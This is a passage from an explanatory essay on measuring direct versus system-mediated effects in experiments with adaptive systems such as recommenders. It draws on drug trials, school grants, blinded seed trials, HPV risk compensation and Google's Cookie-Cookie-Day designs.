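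E[Y(1, R(0))] = average over C of Σᵣ E[Y | Z = 1, R = r, C] × P(R = r | Z = 0, C)

The formula takes treated users' viewing time for each kind of feed and user, and weights it by how often untreated users of that kind get that feed. In the example, C would record whether a user is loyal or casual. But no casual user without notifications has a plain feed, so the trial has no data for the casual users' part of the formula. Statisticians call this a failure of positivity, the requirement that every relevant response has some chance of occurring for every kind of user. If the recommender kept a random tenth of casual users without notifications on the plain feed, they would average 30 minutes. The formula would then give (70 + 30)/2 = 50, and the direct effect would correctly be −10.

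The intervention must not affect the characteristics in C. This condition is hard to meet when the system reacts to behaviour. Suppose users who lose their notifications open the app less often, and the recommender changes their feeds in response. Opening the app less often also affects viewing time apart from the change in feeds. If C omits how often users open the app, the recommender's response is no longer as good as random, but including it removes part of the effect the operator wants to measure. A complete log of the recommender's inputs would not solve this problem.

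### Incompatible conditions and path-specific effects

Even without that complication, researchers cannot observe both the feed with notifications, R(0), and viewing time without them for the same user. The natural direct effect depends on both. To combine them, researchers assume that Y(1, r) is independent of R(0) among users with the same characteristics. Miles notes that researchers can neither enforce this assumption by experiment nor refute it with data.

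*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) avoids such combinations by considering only treatments that a future trial could give. It divides the treatment into one component that acts on the response and another that acts on the outcome by other routes. For example, if a recommender reads a record of whether each user receives notifications, an operator could stop the notifications and leave the record unchanged. Users would experience the removal, but the record would not show it to the recommender. Under standard assumptions, this method gives the same answers as the older one, except when there is a "recanting witness".

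A recanting witness is a variable, W, that the intervention affects and that influences the outcome both along a path the experimenter wants to count and along one the experimenter wants to exclude. For example, how often people open the app changes viewing time both directly and through the feed. To isolate the direct effect, W would need its treated value on one path and its untreated value on the other. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) worked out in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* when controlled experiments can identify an effect that runs along some paths and not others. A recanting witness makes identification impossible, even if no hidden factor influences more than one of the variables.

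For example, let W be whether a user opens the app in the morning. The recommender makes one evening feed for users who did and another for users who didn't. Users watch for 60 minutes in the evening if they get the feed made for what they did that morning, and 40 minutes if they get the other one. The share of users who open the app in the morning is half, whether or not notifications are sent. In one version of the app, the same users open it either way. In another, half the users open it only when notified and the other half only when not notified.

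The two versions give identical results in any experiment that sets the notifications, the morning visit, the feed, or some combination of these. But they would differ if the operator removed the notifications and gave each user the evening feed they would have had with notifications. In the first version, the feed would suit everyone, viewing would stay at 60, and the direct effect would be zero. In the second, the feed would suit nobody, viewing would fall to 40, and the direct effect would be −20. The operator would need to see the same user's morning both with and without notifications to tell the versions apart.

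*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) applies this limit to AI agents that act over several time steps. A variable that the agent changes at the first step affects later rewards by several routes, which makes that variable a recanting witness. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt conclude that experiments alone can identify such effects only over a single step.

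### Designs that also manipulate the response

An experimenter who can influence the response as well as the intervention needs fewer assumptions. *Experimental Designs for Identifying Causal Mechanisms* (Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto, 2013) compares several ways of influencing the response.

In the parallel design, the experimenter randomly divides people between two experiments. The first randomises only the intervention and records the system's response, which identifies the total effect. The second randomises both the intervention and the response, which identifies the controlled effects. For the sport and cooking app, the first experiment has two arms, with and without notifications, and the recommender chooses the feed in both. The second has four arms, in which the operator imposes a sport or cooking feed, with or without notifications. The design requires that a feed has the same effect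 whether the operator imposes it or the recommender chooses it.

The six averages still don't identify the natural direct effect. They would be the same if losing notifications reversed everyone's taste and the recommender adapted. Sports fans would then watch for 50 minutes if shown cooking videos, but only 20 with their old feed. The natural direct effect would be −40 and the response would add 30, instead of −10 and 0. In general, the parallel design gives a range of possible values for the natural direct effect. It gives a single value if the intervention's effect on each person doesn't depend on the response, because the controlled and natural direct effects are then equal.

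Sometimes an experimenter can push the system's response in some direction but cannot set it. For example, the operator of a recommender might be able to raise the weight on sport but not dictate what the feed shows. The encouragement design randomises such pushes alongside the intervention. It assumes that a push affects viewing only through the feed and never moves anyone's feed the opposite way. The results apply only to users whose feeds the push changes, who may differ from other users. Without further assumptions, the design again gives only a range for the effect.

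The crossover design observes each person in two periods. In the first, the operator leaves the notifications on and records the feed. In the second, the operator turns them off and imposes the recorded feed, which yields Y(1, R(0)) for the same user. In the sport and cooking app, the result would be 50 minutes in the original case and 20 if tastes had reversed, so this design can distinguish cases that the parallel design cannot. It works only if the first period has no lasting influence on the second, which is doubtful for people because their habits and interests change. Few people want to watch last week's videos again, so the operator could at best repeat the same mix of subjects.

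### A worked interventional estimand from a drug trial

Doctors in a drug trial can have the same role as a recommender. Rytgaard, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of treatment effects in presence of differential use of post-randomization concomitant medication*, analyse LEADER, a trial that randomly assigned 9,340 patients with type 2 diabetes to the drug liraglutide or a placebo. The original analysis found that liraglutide reduced the rate of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths by 13%. But doctors could also prescribe other drugs, and they tend to do so when a patient's HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, gets too high. Among patients not already on insulin, 47% of the placebo group started it during the trial, compared with 30% of the liraglutide group.

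If the added drug protects the heart, the placebo group benefits more from it and the measured effect of liraglutide shrinks. Simple corrections shrink it further. Dropping patients from the analysis when they start insulin removes more high-risk patients from the placebo group, which makes the placebo look better than it is. Adjusting for HbA1c during the trial removes any benefit that liraglutide produces by lowering HbA1c.

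Rytgaard and colleagues instead ask what would have happened if insulin use had followed the same pattern in both groups:

ψ = E[Y(1, G)] − E[Y(0, G)]

Y is 1 if the patient has a cardiovascular event within 42 months and 0 otherwise. G is a sequence of random insulin decisions, one at each visit. The chance of insulin is that of an average participant with similar characteristics at the start and a similar history of insulin use. It does not depend on HbA1c during the trial. If it did, G would reproduce the doctors' actual behaviour, including the imbalance, and ψ would be the total effect. Everyone in the liraglutide group is also assumed to keep taking the drug.

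To estimate ψ, they start at the last visit and predict the outcome from each patient's history, including HbA1c. They average these predictions over the possible insulin decisions, using the probabilities given by G instead of the decision actually made, then work backwards and repeat this for each earlier visit. They also correct the predictions with weights that compare each decision's probability under G with its actual probability. The method assumes that the data include everything that affected both the treatment decisions and the outcome.

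The weights are the reason not to simply estimate what would happen if nobody took insulin. A patient with high HbA1c might have only a 5% chance of staying off insulin at a given visit, and would get a weight of 20 for doing so. After four such visits, the weight would be 160,000, and that patient could dominate the estimate. In the LEADER data, the estimates for "nobody takes insulin" and "everybody takes insulin" were so imprecise that they were compatible with no effect. The estimate based on G was nearly as precise as the ordinary one and remained statistically significant.

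It was also almost the same size as the ordinary estimate, because insulin hardly affects cardiovascular risk. LEADER therefore illustrates the method but doesn't show a large offset. In simulations where the extra drug worked as well as the trial drug, the choice of estimand mattered more, and the effect was largest when nobody took the extra drug.

### Whether software makes the direct effect easier to find

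The operator of an AI system can rerun its program, whereas a doctor cannot say exactly what she would have prescribed to the same patient in the other group. If the operator can use a rerun to compute the system's untreated response, and can then impose that response, the third arm seems easy to create.

Farquhar and colleagues use a similar approach to train agents that have no incentive to manipulate "delicate" parts of the world, such as users' preferences. They score each action by the reward it would bring if preferences developed as they would have under a default action. This score has the same form as Y(1, R(0)). They suggest obtaining those preferences by simulating the default behaviour, by applying a rule for how preferences normally change, or by freezing preferences at their present value. In a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, all three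 methods reduced the drift in preferences with little loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to training time. However, the researchers had written the rules that governed the simulated users, so they could calculate what those users would have done. They recommend simulating the default behaviour only where the whole system can be simulated well enough.

The definitions imply that the method works for a single decision with real users, although this is a deduction and not an experimental result. Just after the notifications stop, the recommender's other inputs all date from before the change. The operator can therefore run the recommender as though the notifications were still on, save the resulting feed, which is R(0), and show it to the user. This requires no assumption about incompatible conditions, because the operator can compute the untreated feed for a treated user. If the recommender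 makes random choices, the operator must also keep those the same or accept a draw from the same distribution.

By the second day, the user has opened the app less and watched different videos than they would have with notifications. R(0) now depends on the history they would have had, which the operator did not observe and cannot recover from the program alone. Under personalisation, the algorithm itself does not change, so running the "untreated" algorithm on the treated user's actual history gives R(1), and the whole 8-minute offset remains.

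The operator can still use one of three substitutes. The first is to freeze each user's profile at the start of the trial. This stops further personalisation, but the feed grows stale, so the control group's profiles must be frozen too. The difference between the two groups is then the direct effect with a feed that is growing stale, which might differ from the direct effect with a fresh one. The second is to copy feeds from similar users who still have notifications, which keeps the feeds fresh and gives an interventional effect. The third is to simulate the missing behaviour, which gives the natural effect only if the model of the user is right.

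The direct effect is easier to identify when an AI agent runs in a fully simulated environment, because a researcher can restore the same starting state, repeat the same random choices and run the task both with and without the intervention. Having both histories removes the obstacle that Avin and colleagues identified for ordinary experiments. But imposing the actions from the untreated run on the treated run may not make sense. If a reviewer blocks an agent's order for a replacement part, the next action from the untreated run might be to track a delivery that now doesn't exist. Repeated randomisation within a task avoids this problem by leaving the agent free to respond after each intervention, but it measures a total effect from that point on.

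### Which effect to estimate for which decision

An operator deciding whether to launch a change needs the total effect under full rollout, after the system has had time to respond. Holding the feed fixed in the first app would give a direct effect of −10 minutes, which might lead the operator to reject a change whose total effect is only −2 minutes. If a regulation will fix the feed, the relevant quantity is the controlled direct effect at that feed.

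Natural effects are the best match for explaining a mechanism, because they divide the total effect exactly into the part that runs through the response and the rest. They also meet Miles's criterion that a measure of an indirect effect should be zero whenever no individual has an indirect effect. If only an interventional effect is available, the operator can report how viewing would change under a different distribution of feeds, but should be careful about saying that the recommender caused part of the result.

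Predicting the effect with a new model version takes more information. The quantity is

E[Y(1, R_new(1)) − Y(0, R_new(0))]

so the operator needs to know both how the new version responds and how users react to the feeds it chooses. In the minutes-of-use model, a new recommender that found responding four times as costly would turn a total effect of −2 into −5. The direct effect of −10 would carry over, because in that model it is the same for every feed. In the sport and cooking app it would not. A new version that often chose the wrong subject would make the loss of notifications more damaging.

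An operator can check whether the direct effect depends on the feed by randomising both notifications and which of two fixed feeds is shown. This tests an interaction, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises about four times the sample needed to detect a main effect.

Under the document's 33 guidelines, researchers should also set out in advance the steps by which the system is supposed to affect the outcome, track how much participants use it, and make their main comparison between the groups as assigned. They should not draw conclusions about mechanisms the trial did not test, or apply results to a new model version without further evidence. These rules would help in any of the cases above, but according to the document, nobody has yet shown that following them improves research.

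None of the 33 guidelines covers a system that changes its behaviour because of the intervention. In them, the AI system is the treatment, and researchers should keep it constant. The recommended sentence for reporting a result includes the population, the type of AI access, the size of the effect, the comparison and the period. An operator could fill in all of these for the notification trial without saying whether the feed was free to change.

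## Field trials with people that measured both effects

When a school gives its pupils notebooks, their families can stop buying them, but only if they know in time. Das, Dercon and colleagues (2013) used this in *School Inputs, Household Substitution, and Test Scores* to estimate the effect of a school grant before and after families adjust their own spending. The grant is the intervention, and the families' spending is the response.

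### School grants in India and Zambia

In 2005, a lottery in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh gave 100 government-run schools a grant of 125 rupees (about $3) per pupil, while another 100 served as controls. The funded schools spent most of the money on stationery, workbooks and classroom materials such as charts. The grant ran for two years. In the first, it came as a surprise well after the start of term, when most families had already bought supplies. In the second, families expected it, and many waited to see what the school would provide.

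Because the grant was a surprise in the first year, households spent what they would have spent without it. Two-arm trials normally lack this combination of a grant and unchanged household spending. The first-year result therefore approximates the direct effect of the grant, and the second-year result approximates the total effect.

| | First year, grant unexpected | Second year, grant expected |
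|---|---|---|
| Household spending per rupee of grant | No detectable change | Fell by 0.76 rupees |
| Effect on test scores that year, in standard deviations | 0.085 (standard error 0.038) | 0.02 (standard error 0.043) |

The evidence on spending is strong. Das and colleagues could rule out an offset much below half, though they could not rule out a complete offset. The evidence on test scores is weaker. The 95% confidence interval for the second year runs from −0.064 to 0.104, which includes the first year's estimate, so the scores alone do not prove that the second grant achieved less. Estimating the second year's effect separately is also difficult because pupils lose some of the previous year's gains.

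The lottery randomised the grant but not whether families expected it. Every school in the programme got the unexpected grant first, so anything else that changed between the years could also explain the difference. For example, teachers might have worked harder when the money was new. But Das and colleagues found no difference in teachers' attendance or activity, and schools bought much the same things in both years. In the same region, schools that received an extra teacher or performance pay showed larger gains after two years than after one, which counts against a general novelty effect. Das and colleagues do not claim to have proved that lower household spending caused the smaller gain. They suggest randomising the grant and the information about it separately.

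In Zambia, the study compared two sources of school funding in 2002. The government gave every school a fixed, well-publicised grant of $600 or $650, so small schools received more per pupil. District offices also gave some schools money that was hard to predict. Across 172 schools, pupils' progress was unrelated to the size of the predictable grant per pupil. In schools that received the unpredictable money, scores in both English and mathematics rose by about 0.10 standard deviations more than in schools that did not, with standard errors of about 0.05.

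Family spending may explain this. Among 34 remote schools with household data, the half with larger predictable grants received 6,243 kwacha (about $1.75) more per pupil, but families there spent 5,860 kwacha less on each child, so total spending was almost the same. However, the Zambian study was not randomised, and only four of these schools received any unpredictable money, so it provides little evidence about how families respond to unexpected grants.

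### Open and blind trials of cowpea seed

Blinding keeps people from responding to a treatment by hiding whether they received it, whereas a surprise leaves them no time to respond. In *Behavioral Responses and the Impact of New Agricultural Technologies*, Bulte, Beekman and colleagues (2014) randomly divided 583 households of cowpea farmers in Tanzania into four groups, two in an open trial and two in a double-blind trial. In the open trial, farmers knew whether they had received modern or traditional seed. In the double-blind trial, neither the farmers nor the staff who handed out the seed knew which type it was. Both types looked alike and had the same purple dusting, and 96% of the blinded farmers said they could not tell which they had.

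| | Open, modern | Open, traditional | Blind, modern | Blind, traditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average harvest (kg) | 9.9 | 7.2 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| Average yield (kg per square metre) | 0.071 | 0.047 | 0.057 | 0.042 |

In the open trial, the modern seed produced a 36% larger harvest than the traditional seed. In the blind trial, the difference was only 5% and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Farmers who knew they had traditional seed harvested less than farmers who had the same seed without knowing it. Bulte and colleagues conclude that the farmers' behaviour, rather than the seed, explains essentially all of the gain in the open trial.

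Some of that behaviour is visible in the data. Farmers who knew they had traditional seed planted it on plots averaging 284 square metres, compared with 342 for those who knew they had modern seed and 349 for blinded farmers. Of those who knew they had modern seed, 67% reported planting it in good soil, compared with 47% and 48% in the other groups. Household labour and the use of fertiliser or pesticide did not differ detectably. Adjusting for the recorded inputs barely reduced the gap in harvests between informed and blinded farmers with traditional seed, so the trial did not record most of the response, if it was real. An analyst with only the open trial could not have removed the effect of that response on harvests by adjusting for what farmers reported.

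The trial is too small to support the conclusion firmly. The seed's estimated effect is 2.1 kg larger in the open trial than in the blind one, but the published averages and standard deviations imply a standard error of about 2.0 kg for that difference. Harvest data are also missing for 44% of the households, mostly because farmers never planted the seed. The pattern is different for yields, which are available for fewer farms, because traditional seed yielded about as much per square metre in the open trial as in the blind one. Bulte and colleagues prefer total harvest as the measure because plot size is itself part of the farmers' response.

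### What a blind trial measures

To interpret the two trials, Bulte and colleagues use a model by Chassang, Padró i Miquel and Snowberg, economists who study how participants' hidden effort affects trials. A treatment can look weak because it is weak, or because people who expect little from it make little effort. Let z be 1 for modern seed and 0 for traditional, and let b be the farmer's effort. Effort depends on how likely the farmer thinks it is that the seed is modern. It is 0 for a farmer who is sure the seed is traditional and 1 for one who is sure it is modern. The harvest is

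Y = α + βz + γb + δzb

where β is the effect of the seed alone, γ is the effect of full effort with traditional seed, and δ is the extra harvest from combining modern seed with full effort. An open trial measures β + γ + δ, because both seed and effort change. In a blind trial with even odds, effort is the same in both groups, so the difference is β + b(½)δ.

Suppose β is 1 kg, γ is 2 kg, δ is 1 kg and blinded farmers make half the full effort. The measured effect is then 4 kg in the open trial and 1.5 kg in the blind trial. The blind trial measures a direct effect at the effort level of farmers who are unsure which seed they have planted. At the effort level of farmers who know their seed is traditional, the direct effect would be only 1 kg.

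An experimenter can learn more by varying the odds of treatment. Suppose farmers in one blinded group know they each have a 10% chance of getting modern seed, and farmers in another know they have a 90% chance. Comparing farmers with the same seed across the groups shows the effect of the extra effort, and comparing seeds within each group shows whether the seed's effect depends on effort. Chassang and his co-authors also proposed "selective trials", in which participants can change their own chance of treatment at a cost, revealing how much they value it. Bulte and colleagues note that such trials need large samples.

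### An outcome that only behaviour can change

Researchers can sometimes separate the two effects without blinding anyone. *Using Non-Targeted HPV Infections in Studies with Risk Compensation* (Etiévant, 2026) considers vaccines against human papillomavirus (HPV), a sexually transmitted virus with many strains, only some of which each vaccine targets. If vaccinated women feel protected and take more risks, their exposure to all strains rises, and this "risk compensation" offsets part of the vaccine's benefit. An unblinded trial preserves this difference in behaviour, while a blinded trial removes it because participants do not know whether they received the vaccine.

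Researchers can use infections with unrelated, non-targeted strains to measure the change in behaviour, since the vaccine has no immunological effect on them. Suppose that in an unblinded randomised trial the vaccine cuts the risk of targeted infection by 60% for a given level of exposure, but vaccinated women's exposure rises by 25%. Targeted infections in the vaccinated group are then 0.4 × 1.25 = 0.5 times as common as in the control group, and non-targeted infections are 1.25 times as common. Dividing 0.5 by 1.25 gives the direct effect, a ratio of 0.4.

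This calculation assumes that behaviour changes the risk of both kinds of infection in the same proportion, which is plausible because they spread by the same route. In an observational study, women who choose vaccination may already behave differently. The same division then removes both that difference and any change in behaviour after vaccination, so it can give the direct effect but not the total effect.

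Etiévant tested the method on simulated observational studies of 10,000 women. The method's average error was between 1% and 4% of the direct effect, measured on a logarithmic scale, compared with 78% to 124% for standard methods. But the simulations satisfied the proportionality assumption by design and used no patient data. Evidence suggests that women change their sexual behaviour little after HPV vaccination, so the offset may be small in practice.

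### Expectations about the policy and the evidence

People's responses also depend on what they think will happen next. Of the farmers who received modern seed, 58% said their harvest was no better than the previous year's. Bulte and colleagues expect the same farmers would put less into the crop if the trial were repeated.

*Natural Experiment Policy Evaluation* (Hennessy and Strebulaev, 2015) analyses this problem in a model of firms that invest while government policy changes at random. The firms know how often policy changes, and because equipment lasts for years, they care about future tax rules as well as current ones. Suppose a government switches a tax break on and off at random, leaving it in each state for five years on average, and firms discount future returns on equipment by 10% a year, including wear. In a simple case of the model, the difference in investment between the two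 states is then a fifth of what it would be if firms thought each state permanent.

With more than two possible policies, the response can have the wrong sign. If firms expect a very generous tax break and get a smaller one, they invest less, although the new rules are more generous than the old ones. Hennessy and Strebulaev show that the measured response equals the effect of a permanent, unexpected change only if firms expect no further change on average.

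Firms may also expect the government to act on the results of an experiment. In *The Paradox of Policy-Relevant RCTs and Natural Experiments*, Chemla and Hennessy (2016) imagine a trial that randomly exempts some firms from a limit on pollution. Firms in an industry that gains a lot from polluting would normally invest heavily once exempt. But if they think the government will tighten the limit after learning how much they gain, they may hardly invest at all. Each firm in the model is planning for the policy it expects, and is too small to influence the result by holding back.

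Paradoxically, the experiment gives an unbiased estimate only if the government cannot or will not use the result. Chemla and Hennessy's later version about tax rates, *Rational Expectations and The Paradox of Policy-Relevant Natural Experiments*, adds that the bias is largest when firms care a lot about the future and the government can make a large change soon after the experiment. The difference between treated and control firms can be free of this bias only under restrictive assumptions about the costs of investing. These papers are theoretical, so they show how expectations could distort a trial, not how often this happens.

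### Applying the designs to AI systems

We can learn almost nothing about AI systems from the size of the offset in these studies, since it seems to have varied with the intervention even within Andhra Pradesh. Indian families offset about three quarters of the grant because they could easily stop buying notebooks that the school supplied. In a parallel experiment there, an extra teacher had the same effect in both years, perhaps because parents with little schooling cannot easily replace a teacher.

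The designs are more useful. An operator whose recommender prepares each day's feeds overnight could copy the surprise grant by stopping notifications in the morning, once the feeds are fixed. The difference between treated and control users that day is the direct effect. If the recommender updates the feed whenever someone opens the app, the direct effect may be measurable for only minutes.

The HPV method needs an outcome that the recommender's response changes but the intervention does not directly change. Suppose users watch videos in the same app on a phone and a television, with notifications only on the phone. A change in television viewing after the notifications stop might measure the effect of the changed feed. This would fail if people who watched less on their phones watched more on television instead.

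Software is harder to blind than farmers are, because it keeps adjusting its output after users' behaviour starts to reveal the assignment. Even if the operator hides which users have lost their notifications, the recommender can still respond when those users open the app less. The cowpea farmers could also have recognised the seed as the plants grew, but by then they had already chosen the plot and most other inputs.

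An operator could check the blinding by training a separate model to predict, from the recommender's inputs alone, which users had lost their notifications. If the model does better than chance, those inputs contain information about the treatment that the recommender could respond to. Freezing every user's profile would restore the blinding, but the trial would then measure the direct effect with out-of-date feeds, just as the blind seed trial measured an effect at the level of effort farmers chose when they were unsure which seed they had. Blinding an AI agent may be impossible. If the intervention removes a tool that the agent needs, the agent will detect the change when it tries to use the tool.

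Expectations matter only if something in the system looks ahead. A recommender that ranks videos by predicted viewing time today would respond the same way to a two-week trial as to a permanent change, but the engineers who maintain it have reason to respond differently. In the earlier example, retuning the recommender used the equivalent of 10 units of its objective and gained 40 after a loss of 10 minutes. If the trial lasts for only a fifth of the period over which the engineers would count that gain, retuning gains 8 units, which is less than the 10 it uses, so they will leave the recommender alone. The trial then measures a loss of 10 minutes, although a permanent change would cause a loss of only 2. An operator with enough separate markets could test for this by randomising whether the change is temporary or permanent and telling the engineers which it is.

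## Platform tests of personalised systems

A recommender that personalises can respond to an intervention even if nobody retunes or retrains it. Suppose a film service starts to label films that have won awards, and film A has won one but film B has not. When the service recommends film A, users watch it 5% of the time without the label and 20% of the time with it. When it recommends film B, they watch it 10% of the time whether or not the service uses labels. The recommender learns from each user's own history which film does better, so it ends up recommending film B to users who never see the label and film A to users who have seen it for several weeks.

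The label raises the watch rate, the share of recommended films that users watch, from 10% to 20%, so the total effect is 10 percentage points. If the recommender had kept showing film B, which has no label, the watch rate would have stayed at 10%. The direct effect is therefore zero, and the whole gain comes from the recommender's response.

### Immediate, user-learning and personalisation effects

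Users adapt as well, which makes the recommender's response harder to isolate. Researchers call these changes in users' habits or preferences "user learning". Microsoft tested a button on msn.com that opened the Mail app instead of the Outlook.com website, and the gap in clicks between the two versions shrank rapidly day by day. *Novelty and Primacy* attributes this to confused users who were used to the old button and kept clicking until they learned that it had changed. Microsoft stopped the test midway to avoid annoying users.

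To separate user learning from personalisation, let Y(z, r, u) be a user's outcome today. Here z is whether the intervention is in place today, r is what the recommender does given the user's history, and u is the user's present habits and preferences. R(1) and U(1) are the recommender's behaviour and the user's habits after a long period with the intervention. R(0) and U(0) are the same things after an equally long period without it. The total effect is

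E[Y(1, R(1), U(1)) − Y(0, R(0), U(0))]

and it is the sum of three effects:

Immediate effect = E[Y(1, R(0), U(0)) − Y(0, R(0), U(0))]

User-learning effect = E[Y(1, R(0), U(1)) − Y(1, R(0), U(0))]

Personalisation effect = E[Y(1, R(1), U(1)) − Y(1, R(0), U(1))]

The immediate effect is the intervention's effect on its first day, before users or the system adapt. The user-learning effect is the additional effect of changes in users, and the personalisation effect is the additional effect of changes in recommendations. Platform researchers call the immediate effect the "direct effect". In the notification example, however, the direct effect holds only the system's response fixed. Users can still change, so it equals the immediate effect plus the user-learning effect. The personalisation effect is the contribution of the system's response.

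These definitions add the change in users before the change in recommendations, and the order can affect how the total effect is divided. Suppose users gradually learn to trust the award label, and after some weeks they watch film A 25% of the time instead of 20%. The total effect is then 15 points. There is no label to trust when film B is in the feed, so the user-learning effect is zero and the personalisation effect is 15 points. If we changed the recommendations first, personalisation would contribute 10 points and user learning 5. The extra 5 points require both changes, and these definitions assign them to personalisation.

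### Google's Cookie-Cookie-Day design

People click on adverts more or less readily depending on the adverts they have seen before, and Google's search-advertising team wanted to measure this user learning. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) calls these changes "ads sightedness" and "ads blindness". They develop over months, so an A/B test that lasts a few days misses them.

A longer A/B test includes user learning but does not separate it from the immediate effect, which is often much larger and varies with the season and other updates to the system. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, found it basically impossible to correct for these variations by modelling. Their simplest solution was a "post-period", in which both groups get the old version after months in which only one group had the new version. Because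 both groups now have the same treatment, any remaining difference must come from what happened earlier. However, the results arrive only after the long treatment has ended.

The Cookie-Cookie-Day design, or CCD, gives results during the trial. A cookie is a small file through which a website recognises a browser, and Google used cookies as stand-ins for users. The experimenter proceeds as follows:

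1. Give a random group the new version every day. This is the long-treated group.
2. Each day, draw a fresh random sample from a large separate pool and give it the new version for that day only. This is the newly treated group. Members of the pool get the old version on almost every other day.
3. Compare the two groups' outcomes on the same day. Both have the new version, so the immediate effect cancels and the difference reflects their different pasts.

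Comparisons with a control group that always has the old version give the other effects. The newly treated group minus the control group gives the immediate effect, and the long-treated group minus the control group gives the total effect.

Hohnhold and colleagues used the design to follow people's willingness to click through 10 changes to the number and ranking of adverts. In each case, it moved towards a new steady level, roughly along the curve

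L(t) = α(1 − e^(−βt))

where t is time, α is the eventual effect and β is the speed of learning. The eventual effect differed between the changes, but one speed fitted all of them reasonably well. Google later cut the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues report was good for both users and the business.

Cookies identify people imperfectly. Someone with a phone and a laptop may have one cookie in the long-treated group and another in the control group, which makes the comparison less accurate.

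### How personalisation passes for user learning

CCD measures user learning correctly if a user's past matters only through its influence on the user. In a personalised system, the past also determines the recommendations. The difference between the long-treated and newly treated groups is

E[Y(1, R(1), U(1)) − Y(1, R(0), U(0))]

which is the user-learning effect plus the personalisation effect.

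In the film example, the recommender shows film A to long-treated users, who watch it 20% of the time. Newly treated users have a history without labels, so the recommender shows them film B, and they watch it 10% of the time. The CCD estimate of user learning is 10 percentage points. The true figure is zero, because long-treated and newly treated users would react the same way to the same film.

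A post-period would give a different wrong answer. Once the service removes the label, the recommender still shows film A for a while to users who previously saw it labelled. They watch it only 5% of the time, while control users, who see film B, watch 10% of the time, so the apparent user learning is −5 percentage points. An operator who runs both designs and gets estimates with opposite signs has reason to suspect personalisation.

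The error in CCD can hide harm. Suppose the labels gradually irritate people, and after a few weeks their viewing rate for every film is 4 percentage points lower. Long-treated users then watch film A 16% of the time, and the CCD estimate of user learning is a gain of 6 points. The operator may conclude that people have come to like the labels.

The error can also make a harmless change look harmful to users. Suppose the recommender favours films that people open, while the operator measures how many they finish. With the label, people open film A 20% of the time instead of 5%, but they finish it 4% of the time either way. They open film B 10% of the time and finish it 8% of the time, with or without labels on other films. The recommender moves long-treated users to film A, so they finish 4% of recommended films, while newly treated users still get film B and finish 8%. The CCD estimate of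 user learning is therefore −4 points, although users have not changed.

Hohnhold and colleagues considered whether an unnoticed fault, such as a bias in the selection of cookies that survive for a long time, might explain their results. They thought this unlikely because the quality of the adverts predicted the measured learning, and quality has no obvious connection with cookie survival. This is a good argument against a cookie bias, but it would not rule out personalisation as an explanation. Better adverts attract more clicks, and in a personalised system those clicks also change which adverts people see next.

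The decision whether to launch the labels with the present recommender depends only on the total effect, so confusing the two effects does little harm there. The confusion matters when the operator treats user learning as a sign of whether people are satisfied.

### Swapping or freezing users' histories

One remedy is to switch personalisation off while measuring user learning, but users may dislike the result. In a Google test, people who got non-personalised adverts clicked to close an advert 21% more often, and clicks on "Seen this ad multiple times" as the reason rose by 29%.

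Two newer designs, CCD-Switch and CCD-Freeze, leave personalisation on for most people. Each adds one group to CCD. People in this group have the intervention every day but get recommendations meant for someone who has never had it. CCD-Switch corresponds to the earlier idea of copying feeds from similar users, and CCD-Freeze to the earlier idea of freezing profiles.

In CCD-Switch, the experimenter takes these steps:

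1. Randomly divide users into the three CCD groups and a swapped group.
2. Give the swapped group the intervention every day, so that its members learn as the long-treated users do.
3. Match each swapped user to a newly treated user who behaved similarly before the experiment.
4. Let the recommender use the matched user's history instead of the swapped user's own.

The recommender then behaves as though the swapped user had never had the intervention. The results for the film service would be:

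| Group | Sees the label | History that the recommender uses | Film shown | Watch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Never | Their own | B | 10% |
| Newly treated | Today only | Their own, without labels | B | 10% |
| Swapped | Every day | A similar user's, without labels | B | 10% |
| Long-treated | Every day | Their own, with labels | A | 20% |

Subtracting each row from the one below it gives one effect. These differences correctly give zero for the immediate effect, zero for the user-learning effect and 10 points for the personalisation effect.

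The weak point is the matching, because two people who behaved alike before the experiment may not have continued to do so. Writing R_m for the recommendations made from the matched user's history, the bias is

b = E[Y(1, R_m, U(1)) − Y(1, R(0), U(1))]

The design overstates user learning by b and understates personalisation by the same amount, so their sum is still correct. The immediate and total effects are also correct.

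In the sport and cooking app, where the recommender always shows users their favourite subject, both effects are zero if users don't learn. But if one match in ten pairs a sports fan with a cooking fan, a tenth of the swapped users get the wrong subject and watch for 20 minutes instead of 50, so the group averages 47. The experimenter would then report −3 minutes of user learning and +3 of personalisation, although both are zero. The matches should improve with more users to choose from, and the experimenter can also average the recommendations of several similar users.

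CCD-Freeze avoids matching by replacing the swapped group with a frozen group, for whom the recommender uses only behaviour from before the experiment. The frozen group minus the newly treated group estimates user learning, and the long-treated group minus the frozen group estimates personalisation.

This works if people's earlier behaviour is a good guide to what they would do now without the intervention. Suppose the service adds film C during the trial. Film C has won no award, and people watch it 12% of the time. The recommender switches control users and newly treated users to film C but keeps showing film B to frozen users. The frozen users watch 10% of the time and the newly treated users 12%, so the experimenter reports a user-learning effect of −2 points. The experimenter also reports a personalisation effect of 10 points, but the true effect is now 8.

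An operator could remove much of this error by adding another newly treated group whose histories are also frozen. Both sides of the comparison would then get film B, and the estimate of user learning would correctly be zero. Subtracting that estimate from the ordinary CCD result of 8 points would leave the correct personalisation effect. Similarly, in CCD-Switch, giving some newly treated users a matched user's recommendations would expose both sides to bad matches. This would require a fifth group.

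CCD-Switch suits platforms with many users whose interests change quickly. CCD-Freeze is easier to build, since the platform doesn't have to serve one person's recommendations to another, and it should work best when interests are stable. In both designs, users in the swapped or frozen group get worse recommendations. They watch 10% of the films the service shows them, instead of the 20% they would watch if the recommender used their own current history.

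More groups also make the estimates less precise. If an operator divides the same number of users equally among four groups instead of two, each group is half as large, and the margin of error on a difference between two groups rises by about 41%. This is a serious problem when the effect of interest is small, as user learning often is.

### Personalising by cluster

The clustered design does not need the additional group. The operator sorts users with similar interests into fixed clusters, and the recommender uses each cluster's combined history instead of each user's own. The experimenter then runs an ordinary CCD trial. Each cluster contains users from all the groups, so long-treated and newly treated users in the same cluster get the same kind of recommendations, and the difference between them should reflect user learning.

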